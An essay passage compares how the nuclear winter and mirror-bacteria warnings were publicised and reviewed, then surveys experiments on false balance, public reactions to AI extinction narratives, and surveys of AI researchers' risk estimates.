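Turco's group used a one-dimensional model, which treats the atmosphere as a single column of air and so couldn't show winds carrying warmth from the oceans to the land. The group acknowledged this in the text, but most readers remembered the extreme figures for land in the abstract and tables. Scouras and colleagues add that the model left out important feedbacks and didn't accurately represent how rain removes smoke.

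Martin's main complaint is that the authors kept choosing assumptions that favoured the worst case. One scenario produced a nuclear winter from only 100 megatons by having 1,000 bombs burn a vast number of cities, each of just the right size, but readers took it to mean that any war of that size would do the same. Sagan also argued for a threshold, somewhere between 500 and 2,000 warheads, above which a war could cause the catastrophe. This suited his call for governments to cut their arsenals below a definite number, but later researchers doubted that the threshold was sharp.

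The claim about extinction had the weakest support. In a companion paper, the ecologist Paul Ehrlich and 19 co-authors, including Sagan, wrote that the extinction of *Homo sapiens* "cannot be excluded". They took the more severe 10,000-megaton case and applied the temperatures for land to the whole globe. Martin points out that they raised extinction only in the summary and conclusion and never explained how everybody would die. He suggests Tasmania as a counterexample. It is an island in the southern hemisphere, where the cooling would be milder, and it has hydroelectric power and many sheep.

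Ehrlich's group defended itself by arguing that decision-makers ought to know the worst that could happen, while its critics wanted to know what was most likely. Both questions are reasonable, and much of the quarrel came from treating an answer to one as an answer to the other. Newspaper readers would not have realised that "cannot be excluded" is a very low standard of proof.

In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, who had both done important early work on the problem, argued in *Foreign Affairs* that "nuclear autumn" was a better name for the likely effects. They still thought the danger was real, since a cold summer can ruin a harvest even without a freeze. Scouras and colleagues count eleven comprehensive studies in the eight years after the 1983 paper. Many found milder effects than Turco's group had, but most still found significant effects worldwide. Better models in the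 early 1990s again showed large average temperature falls, of 10 to 20°C over land, which supported the idea behind the crude original calculation.

### Criticism of the publicity

Sagan wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that apocalyptic predictions need "higher standards of evidence" than other claims. In the same article, he said a special panel of the National Academy of Sciences had come to conclusions similar to his. The panel did not report for another year, and its members then declined to endorse anyone's numbers.

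The Washington conference was officially about science and not policy, but Sagan found it hard to keep the two apart. When the consumer advocate Ralph Nader asked whether a nuclear first strike would be suicidal for the attacker, Sagan replied that this was a policy question, then said that if "Nation A" made an effective first strike on "Nation B", Nation A would have committed suicide. Martin thinks scientists kept up this distinction because they were hard to challenge as long as they seemed to be reporting facts, which protected their authority. It also left them open to attack from anyone who noticed the politics.

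Russell Seitz, a critic based at Harvard, made that attack in 1986. He argued that supporters of the peace movement had advertised a conjecture as a fact, and he quoted famous physicists who seemed to agree with him. Martin wrote to the physicists to check the quotations. Freeman Dyson, quoted as calling the 1983 study "an absolutely atrocious piece of science", did not believe he had said so. Richard Feynman couldn't remember. Victor Weisskopf, quoted as calling the science "terrible", thought he might have said "unreliable". Jonathan Katz, who had called nuclear winter humbug, confirmed his words.

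Turco's group behaved no better. Turco dismissed Seitz as a stock investment consultant who had never been the main author of a peer-reviewed paper, and Martin found that both claims were apparently wrong. Martin also noticed that the group answered Seitz's scientific points but hardly discussed his political ones. They could have said that they had studied nuclear winter because they opposed the arms race, and that anyone could check their calculations.

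Sagan's campaign also provoked an organised response. In 1984 a small group of physicists and astronomers founded the George C. Marshall Institute to support Reagan's planned missile defences. Its leader, Robert Jastrow, was the astronomer who had enjoyed pointing out Sagan's mistake about Velikovsky. The founders pressed news organisations to "balance" stories critical of the defences with favourable ones, and the institute later used the same method on coverage of climate change.

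The publicity affected how people judged the science of nuclear winter, although it had no bearing on how much soot a burning city produces. People associated the theory with Sagan and tended to believe or doubt it according to what they thought of him.

### A committee that included both sides

In early 1983, months before Sagan's article, the Defense Department had asked the National Research Council, which carries out studies for the National Academy of Sciences, to study the question. The council's report, *The Effects on the Atmosphere of a Major Nuclear Exchange* (1985), came from a committee of 18. Its members included Turco, Toon and Birks, who had helped to raise the alarm, along with Katz, two retired vice-admirals and a scientist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. The claimants and a critic had to agree on a text, whereas Brady had only had to face his critics in person.

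*The Effects on the Atmosphere of a Major Nuclear Exchange*, a 1985 National Research Council report, analyzed a hypothetical war of about 6,500 megatons, or half the world's arsenal. It used a plausible middle value for each uncertain quantity, such as the share of burned material that turns into smoke. The report could not confidently endorse any specific numerical conclusion, but it found "a clear possibility" that a major nuclear war would severely affect much of the land in the northern temperate zone.

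Some reviewers of the draft thought even this went too far and wanted the committee to say only that nobody could yet calculate the effects. The committee refused, arguing that with so many lives at stake it might be unwise to wait for a strong scientific case before reporting tentative results, and that readers might mistake a report with no conclusion for a refutation. The second argument deserves more attention than it usually gets, because a careful body will naturally say when it cannot reach a conclusion, and anyone who would like the danger to be imaginary can repeat that as a finding of no danger.

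The compromise drew moderate criticism. Knox (1984), writing to colleagues at Livermore, thought that the committee had played down the uncertainty about smoke from fires and that the report could have been better, but he was relieved that it was as good as it was. Another review, by the international scientific committee SCOPE, avoided both minimum and worst cases and looked for a "middle ground". This approach helps someone who wants to know the most likely outcome, but a government deciding whether to risk a war also needs to know how bad things could get.

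Governments mostly found that nuclear winter supported what they already believed. Sagan used it to argue for deep cuts in nuclear weapons, and Reagan to argue for missile defence. The Defense Department told Congress in 1985 that nuclear winter strengthened the case for preventing war, which the department took to mean maintaining deterrence. Scouras and colleagues think it is unclear whether anyone changed a nuclear policy because of it.

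### The Kuwait oil fires

In January 1991, around the start of the Gulf War, Sagan warned that smoke from burning Kuwaiti oil wells might rise high enough to disrupt harvests across much of southern Asia. S. Fred Singer, a physicist who had criticised nuclear winter since 1984, debated him on television and predicted that the smoke would stay low and wash out within days. Iraqi troops later set fire to more than 600 wells. The sky over the Gulf turned black at noon and temperatures dropped by several degrees, but little of the smoke reached the stratosphere, and Asia's harvests did not suffer. Sagan later listed the forecast among his mistakes in *The Demon-Haunted World*.

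The failed forecast did not refute nuclear winter. Oil wells burn as separate fires spread across a desert, whereas a burning city can produce a firestorm, in which winds rush in from all sides and drive smoke upwards in a single column. But nuclear winter also depends on how high smoke rises, which Sagan had misjudged for the oil fires. His forecast was the closest thing to a test that anyone had, and after it failed, people could reasonably trust his judgement about smoke somewhat less.

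### Forty years later, still uncertain

Research on nuclear winter nearly stopped after the Cold War and picked up again in 2007, when scientists began to model a smaller war between India and Pakistan. One group calculated that such a war would cool the Earth's surface by 1.1°C in the first year and by 1.6°C after five. In 2018 researchers at Los Alamos simulated the same war with the same climate model and reported that "none of the simulations produced a nuclear winter effect". The two groups disagreed about whether the cities contain enough fuel for firestorms, which would send the smoke high into the atmosphere, where it would stay. Without firestorms, rain would remove most of the smoke.

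Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, argues that scientists have divided over nuclear winter according to who employs them. Those at universities and civilian agencies generally expect severe cooling, and those at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons generally doubt it. He thinks both groups have political interests, but he criticizes the weapons scientists more, saying they don't collaborate with their civilian colleagues and claim objectivity for themselves. The pattern seems real but is less tidy than he suggests. Livermore and Los Alamos are both weapons laboratories, but when Livermore's researchers modelled the same war, they found a larger effect than Los Alamos had, though a shorter one than the civilian group had predicted.

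In June 2025 the National Academies published *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*, a new review requested by Congress. Its committee did no modelling of its own and left out radioactive fallout. Many earlier studies had assumed tens of thousands of powerful warheads, far more than countries now have, so the committee described four possible wars, using 2,000 warheads, 400, 150 and one. It traced the effects from explosions to fires, smoke, climate, crops and society, and found that uncertainty builds up at every step.

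The National Academies committee accepted that nuclear war could do severe environmental damage, partly through cooling, but concluded that nobody can yet say with confidence how much cooling a given war would cause or how badly people would suffer. It thought scientists understood the climate fairly well but knew much less about how cities burn and how people would react. It called for researchers to run different models on the same scenarios and compare the results, as climate scientists have done for decades. Speakers at the launch advised researchers to focus less on extreme cases, according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*.

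This is close to what the earlier committee said forty years before, in a report that the chairman of the National Research Council called an "interim statement". The new committee was more cautious in that, as Ross notes, it mostly avoided saying which studies were more believable. That kept it out of the dispute between civilian and weapons scientists, but outsiders needed help judging the studies. A United Nations panel is due to publish an assessment in 2027.

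### Biologists warn against their own goal

In 1974, before anyone had been hurt, biologists paused some of their own work after Paul Berg and other geneticists called for a voluntary halt to certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. Berg later said that no data showed a health risk or ruled one out. The next year, about 150 molecular biologists met at Asilomar in California and agreed on safety rules that shaped later regulation. Sundaram (2023), in *Existential Risk and Science Governance*, describes the meeting as widely admired but narrow. Only one bioethicist attended, the organisers left biological warfare and gene therapy off the agenda, and the scientists may have wanted to head off stricter rules from outside.

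The warning about mirror bacteria also came from scientists themselves. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves, and all known life uses the same form of each main type. A mirror bacterium, which does not exist, would use the opposite forms throughout. Katarzyna Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, had been working towards mirror-image cells, partly out of curiosity about how life works and partly because mirror-image molecules might make long-lasting medicines.

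She gave up that goal. On 12 December 2024 she and 37 co-authors published *Confronting risks of mirror life* in *Science*. Her co-authors included other people who build synthetic cells, immunologists, ecologists, plant scientists and biosecurity specialists. The group wrote that they had at first doubted that mirror bacteria could pose major risks but had become deeply concerned.

Adamala and her co-authors argued that immune systems detect and destroy bacteria with molecules that fit the normal forms, much as a right-handed glove fits only a right hand. A mirror bacterium might therefore infect people, animals and plants without triggering much of an immune response. The viruses and microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not be able to attack it either, so it could spread widely, and nobody could reverse its release. They thought that making one was probably at least ten years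 away. They recommended that nobody try unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe, and that funders refuse to pay for attempts. They did not ask anyone to stop working on mirror-image medicines.

The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria published a 299-page technical report the same day, setting out the evidence and its gaps. They also invited other scientists to challenge them. Meetings followed at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in June 2025 and the University of Manchester that September, and the organisers planned a third in Singapore for 2026. By then hardly anyone defended making a mirror bacterium, and the main dispute was over which earlier steps to restrict. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on creating mirror organisms. In January 2026 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* cited mirror life among the dangers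 it considered when setting its Doomsday Clock.

Some researchers disagree. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory at Westlake University in China makes mirror-image molecules, argued in *Nature* in 2025 that a living mirror organism is a very distant prospect and that broad restrictions could hold back useful research. Andrew Ellington, of the University of Texas at Austin, compared a ban to outlawing the transistor for fear of cybercrime thirty years later. His comparison fits the timing better than the consequences, since engineers can repair a computer system after an attack but nobody could remove a microbe from the soil. The mismatch that might hide a mirror bacterium from immune systems would also stop it from digesting much of the food around it. Adamala's group think it could find enough to live on, but its growth outside a laboratory is one of the less certain parts of their case.

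### What the second group did differently

| | Nuclear winter, 1983 | Mirror bacteria, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| **Outside experts before the announcement** | Almost 100 scientists at a closed meeting | Specialists from several fields, who became co-authors |
| **What a doubter could read on the first day** | A magazine article | The *Science* article and the technical report |
| **What the claimants might gain** | Attention, and support for disarmament | Attention, and support for biosecurity work |
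| **What they might lose** | NASA's goodwill, and Sagan's reputation | A research goal that some of them had pursued |
| **What they asked for** | Deep cuts in nuclear arsenals | An agreement not to build something that nobody can yet build |

Adamala's group, which warned about mirror bacteria, handled publication better than the nuclear winter researchers had. A sceptical immunologist could start checking the technical report for mistakes on the first day, and reporters could ask about the evidence as well as the conclusion. But *Science* had published only the short article, so readers could not take the journal's reputation as assurance that the whole technical report was sound.

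Neither group's way of consulting critics was ideal. The scientists who met in 1983 could object, but the public never saw what they had said. Most of the specialists who examined mirror bacteria eventually signed the warning. If they started out as sceptics, their change of mind is good evidence, but the list of authors can't show how many people remained unconvinced, because those people would not be on it. The National Research Council's committee came closer to a fair test, because Katz stayed on it and remained a critic.

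Adamala had less to gain than Sagan from being believed, since she was calling her own project too dangerous to finish. The same is true of only some of her co-authors, because others work on biosecurity, a field that gets more attention when such a warning succeeds. Motives are also weak evidence of whether a warning is correct. Sagan wanted disarmament but may still have been right about the effect of smoke on the climate, and a biologist can sincerely abandon a project over a danger that turns out to be small.

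Sagan wrote that nobody could check the effects of nuclear war by experiment, "at least not more than once". Reviewers of both claims have therefore broken the danger into steps and asked which ones they can study safely. Researchers can measure the smoke from burning building materials without starting a war, and they can test how immune cells react to individual mirror-image molecules, which cannot reproduce. The results could weaken either claim considerably. For example, if researchers found that cities hold too little fuel for firestorms, there would be much less reason to fear a nuclear winter, whatever the climate models predicted.

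Scientists cannot prove either claim in full, so somebody has to decide how much caution to accept on partial evidence. That decision was much easier for mirror bacteria, because funders could refuse to support a project that was at least a decade from success and lose little if the fear proved groundless. To act on the warning about nuclear winter, governments would have had to give up most of their nuclear weapons, which they believed were keeping them safe.

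## Experiments on how a platform changes what the public believes

The British surveys of 2002 couldn't show that balanced reporting had made people think the evidence on MMR was evenly split, because nobody had controlled who saw the news. In an experiment, researchers randomly choose who sees two opposing experts and who doesn't, then ask everyone the same questions. If the two groups are large and their answers differ, what they saw is probably the reason.

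Most of these experiments are about vaccines or climate change, where experts nearly agree. A few recent ones are about AI.

### A full count of the experts and two comments

Koehler, a psychologist at the University of Waterloo, tested whether a pair of opposing experts could mislead people who already knew how many experts were on each side. He used a panel of economists at leading American universities who vote on policy statements. On this panel, 93% agreed that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than measures such as fuel-economy rules for cars, 5% were uncertain and 2% disagreed. When asked whether a higher federal minimum wage would clearly hurt the job prospects of people with few skills, 38% agreed, 27% were uncertain and 36% disagreed.

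Koehler recruited 402 Americans online and analysed the answers of 393. Each person saw one of four statements, along with a table of the percentages. There was strong agreement among the economists on two of the statements but not on the other two. A randomly chosen group also saw a comment from one economist on each side. For the carbon tax, the supporter wrote, "This is as clear as economics gets". The opponent wrote that no carbon tax big enough for the problem was feasible worldwide.

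The table had already shown how many economists agreed, and the comments added nothing about that. Koehler asked how likely two economists picked at random from the panel were to share an opinion, a question with a correct answer. For the carbon tax it is 0.93² + 0.05² + 0.02², or about 87%, and for the minimum wage it is about 35%. Few people would do the sum, but anyone could see from the table that the probability should be much higher for the carbon tax.

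People who had read the comments saw less difference between the high-agreement statements and the divided ones, mainly because they thought economists agreed less on the carbon tax and the other high-agreement statement. The comments had little effect on answers to the divided questions. Readers were also less willing to say that economists agreed enough on the high-agreement statements to guide government policy. The comments' effect on the perceived difference was real but small, accounting for about 3% of the variation in people's answers (a partial eta squared of 0.028). Whether the table came before or after the comments made no difference to how much agreement people saw.

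Koehler had found the same pattern in three experiments with film reviews, on 195, 300 and 301 people. Given the number of positive, mixed and negative reviews, participants estimated the scores a review site had given ten unnamed films. Some also read an extract from the best review and one from the worst, and Koehler told them he had chosen the extracts this way. Those who read the extracts were worse at telling the acclaimed films from the mediocre ones, by 0.29, 0.35 and 0.59 standard deviations.

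The effect was largest in the experiment where people had to rate each extract, and so had to read it carefully. They gave the acclaimed films an average of 84 out of 100, slightly below the 89 from people who saw only the counts. The effect could be larger at a live debate, where the audience might hear one sentence about what most experts think and then an hour from the debaters. Koehler suspects that a video of two experts arguing would distort people's impressions more than his short written comments did.

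Koehler suggests four reasons why the comments had this effect. People may not discount a comment enough for how it was selected. They may sort opinion into two camps and drift towards putting half the experts in each. Seeing experts disagree may make people generally unsure, so they give less extreme answers. Or two comments that cancel out may dilute the useful information in the table. Koehler thinks dilution is the least likely, because extracts from two typical reviews, which added little to the counts, did not blur people's judgements in the same way. But the evidence against it is weak, because the judgements of people who read typical reviews fell between those of the other two groups and did not differ reliably from either.

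Terzian defends newspaper readers on the grounds that expert disagreement may be the only evidence they have. This defence doesn't apply to Koehler's participants, who had much better evidence on the same screen.

For the AI extinction claim, the minimum wage results are more relevant than the carbon tax results. Experts were divided on the minimum wage, and adding one comment from each side did little harm. This is mildly reassuring for anyone planning a debate about AI, although Koehler's economists could only agree, disagree or say they were uncertain, while opinions on extinction range across probabilities.

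### Telling people where most experts stand

Newspaper readers rarely see a full count of expert opinion. Koehler describes experiments in which the communication researchers Dixon and Clarke gave people articles about the discredited link between vaccines and autism. People who read an article presenting both sides thought experts were less certain and more divided than did those who read only the mainstream view or an unrelated article.

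Other researchers have had less consistent results. Koehler also cites an experiment by Corbett and Durfee in which a dissenting expert's comment had no reliable effect on how certain the science seemed. *Trump Lies, Truth Dies?* reports that balanced stories about fraud in the 2020 American election had almost no effect overall on people's beliefs about it. Most Americans had probably already heard so much about the subject that one more article was unlikely to change their minds. Few people have heard as much about AI and extinction, so a single session might matter more.

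Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker (2017), in *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, tested whether information given in advance could protect people from misinformation. They randomly assigned 714 Americans to five groups. Four of the groups read a mock news article in which climate scientists presented their research and contrarian scientists rejected it. Before the article, some people read that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. Others read a warning about false balance, which explained how the tobacco industry had staged a fake debate to confuse the public. Everyone then estimated how many climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming.

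| What people read | Average estimate of agreement |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 68.9% |
| The balanced article | 63.5% |
| The warning, then the article | 70.0% |
| The 97% figure, then the article | 86.1% |
| Both, then the article | 83.9% |

The balanced article lowered people's estimate of the scientific consensus by about five percentage points, which was barely statistically significant. It had no reliable effect on whether they accepted that humans cause warming or on which policies they supported. The 97% figure raised the estimate by far more than the article had lowered it, but some of that rise may be recall, since Cook and colleagues asked people for the percentage soon after telling them what it was.

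In three experiments on climate change, Imundo and Rapp (2021) found that people who saw a contrarian view thought experts agreed less, even if they also saw the mainstream view. The contrarian's expertise made no difference. When people then read a statement of where most experts stood, this effect disappeared, and in some cases they ended up more convinced of the consensus than before.

This is compatible with Koehler's finding that participants were misled even when they had the complete figures, because the studies measured different effects. Koehler gave everyone the figures and measured how much the comments reduced their benefit. Imundo and Rapp, like Cook and colleagues, measured how much a statement helps people who would otherwise have had no figures. A statement can help a good deal even if opposing comments undo part of that help. *The influence of weight of evidence strategies*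 (2016) reports that such statements remove only some of the uncertainty that conflicting claims create.

In an interview for Northwestern University's *False balance in news coverage of climate change*, Rapp said that two-sided stories can leave people doubting that a consensus exists, unsure what is true, or inclined to pick the more comforting side. If he is right about the last effect, a debate on AI might favour whoever says there is nothing to fear. But during the MMR scare, many parents who heard both sides became more worried.

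The statements that worked in these experiments all said that nearly all experts were on one side. An honest statement about AI would have to say that most researchers think extinction is unlikely, but that many of them don't think the risk is negligible. That is harder to remember than "97% agree", and these experiments did not test anything like it.

### Is it better to turn up or stay away?

Scientists invited to debate someone they consider a crank often fear that accepting will make things worse. *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism* (Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch, 2020) builds on six earlier experiments in which two of the three researchers tested this fear on 1,773 people, mostly in Germany and the United States.

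In those six experiments, people read or heard an interview with someone who denied established science. Five of the interviews were about a vaccine against dysomeria, a disease the researchers had made up, and one was about climate change. Nobody replied to the denier for some people, while for others a defender of the science replied with facts, pointed out a rhetorical trick, or did both. If the denier demanded that a vaccine be 100% safe, for example, the defender could explain that no medical treatment meets that standard.

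The denier did the most damage when nobody replied. Either kind of reply reduced the damage, and combining the two worked no better than using one. Replying showed no sign of backfiring, even among people who already distrusted vaccines. But in five of the six experiments, the audience usually ended with a lower opinion of vaccination or climate action than it started with, whether or not anyone replied. For a scientist who is sure the other side is wrong, the best outcome is therefore no debate, and the worst is a debate that goes ahead with nobody there to reply.

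Edward Condon's boycott of the 1969 UFO symposium looks like a mistake by this test. The threat might have been worth making if it had stopped the event, but the AAAS held it anyway.

Schmid and colleagues later tested whether the balance of guests in a debate changes its effect on viewers. In three experiments, they showed 887 German university students a mock television discussion about the dysomeria vaccine. One version had three guests on each side. The other had five defenders of the vaccine and one opponent, which was closer to the real state of expert opinion. After the second and third experiments, about four in five students could say how many defenders had taken part, yet the five-to-one panel protected students against the opponents' influence no better than the even one.

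In the first two experiments only one guest on each side spoke, so the others only added to the head count. In the third everyone spoke, but Schmid and colleagues kept the arguments the same and divided them among more people. A real panel of five might bring five different arguments, so a larger majority could still help in other ways. But the result counts against the idea that an organiser can convey the balance of opinion just by allocating seats in proportion to it.

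A short text about false balance, which students read before the programme, worked better. In the second experiment it reduced the damage on all three measures: attitudes to the vaccine, willingness to have it and confidence in it. In the third it helped with willingness and confidence but had no reliable effect on attitudes. The effects were small, accounting for about 2% to 4% of the variation in how much people changed. A good reply from a defender accounted for 6% to 11% in the second experiment and 12% to 15% in the third. An organiser who can do only one of these should look for someone who can rebut the speaker well rather than write a warning.

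These researchers made up the disease, so they knew that the vaccine's defenders were right. The organisers of a debate on AI extinction don't know who is right, and if they warned the audience about false balance, they would be telling it to discount a speaker who may be correct. A skilled opponent is a fairer safeguard because either side can have one, but could presumably weaken a true risk claim as easily as a false one. None of these experiments included a speaker who was right about a danger and faced a persuasive expert who was wrong.

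### What happens when people read about AI catastrophe

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They preregistered their hypotheses and methods before collecting the data. Three groups each read five headlines, with a few lines of text under each. One group read about AI as a catastrophic threat, another about present harms such as bias, and the third about benefits. A control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that the headlines would differ in subject but not in tone.

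Hoes and Gilardi found that reading headlines about AI catastrophe made people rate AI as slightly more capable of causing one. On a five-point scale, the rating rose by 0.28 points in February and 0.25 in June. When they asked the same question on a ten-point scale in June, the rise was 0.31 points, but they could not be confident of it. Participants still thought present harms were more likely than catastrophic ones.

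Hoes and Gilardi mainly tested the complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. They found no consistent sign of this. In February, the extinction headlines increased belief that AI could cause present harms, by 0.18 points on a five-point scale. But one result from May pointed the other way, as people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale.

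The drop in May was probably a fluke. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses, and even if all of them were false, three or four would still have passed the usual 5% threshold by chance. After they corrected for this, the May result just missed the threshold, with an adjusted *P* of 0.051. In June they tried again with 4,800 people and found a difference of 0.11 points in the opposite direction, which could easily be chance.

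Someone filling in a rating scale can also give both extinction and biased hiring software nine out of ten, but a conference with one slot left can accept only one of them. The experiments are good evidence of what the public worries about, but not of whether one subject will crowd out the other on a conference programme.

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms, such as saying that it thinks, changes people's views of it. They found that it made little difference. To check that one sitting could change anyone's views at all, they also gave 97 Americans a "Doomsday" packet with excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and other severe harms from AI. The packet included a warning that AI "may soon rival the immense power of nuclear weapons".

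After reading it, people thought worse of AI's effect on society and had less faith in safety testing. Hou and colleagues measured the strength of the evidence with Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The answers about society were about 147,000 times more likely if opinions had changed than if they had not, and the answers about safety testing were about 37 times more likely. But the result was inconclusive on the question closest to the extinction claim, whether humans might lose control of AI.

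The packet seems to have made people gloomier about AI without clearly persuading them of its central argument. But with only 97 readers, the study could have missed a modest change. Hou and colleagues also asked different questions about control before and after the reading, in the same order for everyone, so differences between the questions could have hidden a change or produced one. They compared readers' answers before and after this packet but did not compare them with another group's.

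Neither research team asked people how many AI researchers they thought believed the extinction claim. Koehler, Cook and Imundo all measured perceived consensus, which critics of false balance worry about most. The AI experiments show that alarming material can change people's own opinions a little, but they did not test whether it changes people's idea of what the experts think.

### An evening at Harvard and a debate in Toronto

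In March 2026, about 180 people came to a Harvard event to hear Nate Soares argue that AI will probably kill everyone and then answer Greg Kestin's counterarguments. Before and after the event, organisers asked them how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power if companies went on developing it largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people whose two answers Kestin and Soares could match, the average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

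People who knew less about the subject moved more. The table leaves out the one person who had heard nothing about it before.

| How much people said they already knew | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

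None of the ten self-described experts moved up, and two moved down. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts were better able to appreciate the counterarguments, such as that systems trained on human writing might understand human goals better than earlier designs would. That could be true, but two people are too few to show it. People who know a subject well have usually heard the arguments already, which is enough to explain why most of the experts didn't move.

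Kestin and Soares also report that the median rose from 50% to 70%. This makes the change seem larger than it was, because people chose from seven ranges and the median answer moved up by one, from the 40–60% range to the next. Of the 89 people, 61% gave the same answer both times.

Soares and Kestin, who reported that the event changed minds, were its speaker and moderator. They published their question wording and numbers, and they list several of the study's weaknesses. The most serious is the lack of a control group. Without one, nobody can tell how much of the change came from Soares's arguments and how much came from answering the same question twice or wanting to be polite to the speaker. An anonymous poll reduces that last problem but can't remove it.

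The audience had also chosen to spend an evening on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They arrived with a median estimate of about 50%, ten times the 5% that AI researchers had given in 2023 to a similar question. Forty of the 129 people who answered the first survey have no matching answer in the second, and some of them may have left because they were unconvinced. Kestin and Soares waited until the end to ask people how much they had already known, and by then an hour of argument could have changed how expert they felt.

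Participants also became more confident in their estimates. On a five-point scale, average confidence rose from 2.72 to 3.02 overall, and by 0.8 among those who had known only a little. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people had gained clarity. But these newcomers had become much surer of their answer to a question that divides the experts after only about an hour. A scientific society might hope that a session on such a question would leave some newcomers less sure.

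A formal debate moved opinion slightly in the other direction. In June 2023 the Munk Debates, a Canadian series, put the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat to an audience in Toronto. Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark spoke for it, and Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell spoke against. Support for the motion fell from about 67% of the audience before the debate to about 64% after it. LeCun and Mitchell won because the Munk Debates award victory to the side that gains votes.

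A change of three points is hard to interpret. A few people may have switched, many may have switched in both directions and nearly cancelled out, or somewhat different people may have voted the second time. Because the winner is the side that gains, a supporter also has a reason to vote for the other side at first and then switch. The motion was also vague. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2% could honestly vote either way, and might change sides after reconsidering what "threat" means, without changing that estimate.

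Comparing the two evenings does not establish that a believer with a moderator raises alarm while a debate between two sides lowers it, because the audiences, speakers and questions were all different, and nearly three years of rapid progress in AI separated the events. Testing whether the format matters would require randomly assigning people to a talk or a debate with the same speaker and asking them the same questions.

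### After the audience goes home

In nearly all of this research, people answered questions within minutes of a single reading, talk or debate. A programme committee would want to know what they believe a month later. The effects might fade, but repetition can also make a claim more believable. In *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers*, encountering a sceptical claim just one more time made it seem truer, even to people who accepted the science. A society may therefore have more influence than any of the one-off experiments suggest if it invites the same speaker every year or if newspapers keep reporting on its session.

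Changing what people think experts believe may also do little to change what they support. In *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, about 3,500 people who saw a consensus message estimated expert agreement almost half a standard deviation higher than a similar number who didn't. But *Strong correlational but no causal evidence* reports that messages raised perceived consensus by about 10 percentage points, with no causal evidence that this increased support for vaccination. In *The gateway (mis)belief model*, a reanalysis of two experiments found that misinformation lowered perceived consensus on climate change in both, but reduced worry and support for action in only one.

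Schmid and colleagues measured intentions rather than behaviour, by asking students whether they would have a fictional vaccine against a fictional disease. Even with a real vaccine, people who intend to have it may not get round to it. For AI extinction, it isn't obvious what behaviour researchers should measure, since there is no equivalent of getting vaccinated. They could look at whether people sign petitions, change how they vote or choose a different career, but most of those would take months or years to observe.

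We also learn little from the experiments about how much a scientific society's name adds to a speaker's influence, which is the question that matters most to the society. Neil Levy argued that an invitation from a respected host is itself evidence for the speaker. If so, the same talk should persuade more people at the AAAS than at a commercial festival. None of the experiments on false balance or AI described here tested this by changing only the host. The nearest result is Imundo and Rapp's finding that a contrarian did as much damage without expertise as with it. This suggests that audiences may pay less attention to credentials than Levy thinks they should, but the finding is about a speaker's credentials rather than a host's decision to invite the speaker.

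Researchers could cheaply test whether a scientific society's platform changes what the public believes. They could record one talk about human extinction from AI and show it to four randomly assigned groups, telling the first that a scientific society hosted the talk, the second that a festival hosted it, the third that the society turned the speaker down, and the fourth nothing about the host. They could then ask participants to estimate what share of AI researchers agree with the speaker, and ask again a month later.

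## What AI researchers believe about extinction risk, and whether argument moves them

Anyone who ran that experiment would need to know how many AI researchers actually agree with the speaker, and so does an organiser who wants a panel to reflect opinion in the field. People usually quote a median probability of 5%, from a 2023 survey. That figure is accurate, but it doesn't show how widely the answers varied or how much they depended on the question.

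### Half said 5% or less

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 people who had published in six leading AI venues. They asked 1,321 of them how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species. The mean answer, 16.2%, was three times the median because a minority gave very high estimates.

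Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that the middle 90% of researchers' answers ran from 0% to 70%. So at least one researcher in twenty said zero, and about one in twenty said 70% or more. The upper and lower quartiles were 19 percentage points apart. Since the lower quartile must lie between 0% and 5%, the upper one must lie between 19% and 24%. Roughly a quarter of these researchers therefore saw about a one-in-five chance or higher.

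The answers are three years old, and AI has improved a great deal since. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, ran it again in 2024. The results were still "coming soon" in October 2025, when she defended her methods in AI Impacts' *FAQ*.

It would be a mistake for an organiser to ask chatbots what experts think, because the answers from several of them would suggest a consensus that human experts have never had. Kauk put the 2023 question to 241 language models in November 2026. Their median answer was 10%, twice the researchers' figure, and the middle 90% of models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. Kauk thinks the answers probably reflected the models' training data, including published polls.

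### Changing the question

Grace and colleagues randomly assigned respondents different versions of the question. The 661 people asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by humans' inability to control future AI systems gave a median of 10%, double that for the general version. Their mean was also higher, at 19.4%. The two sets of answers are inconsistent, because losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction and cannot be more likely than all the ways combined. The same thing happened in 2022 with smaller groups. Naming a mechanism probably makes the disaster easier to imagine.

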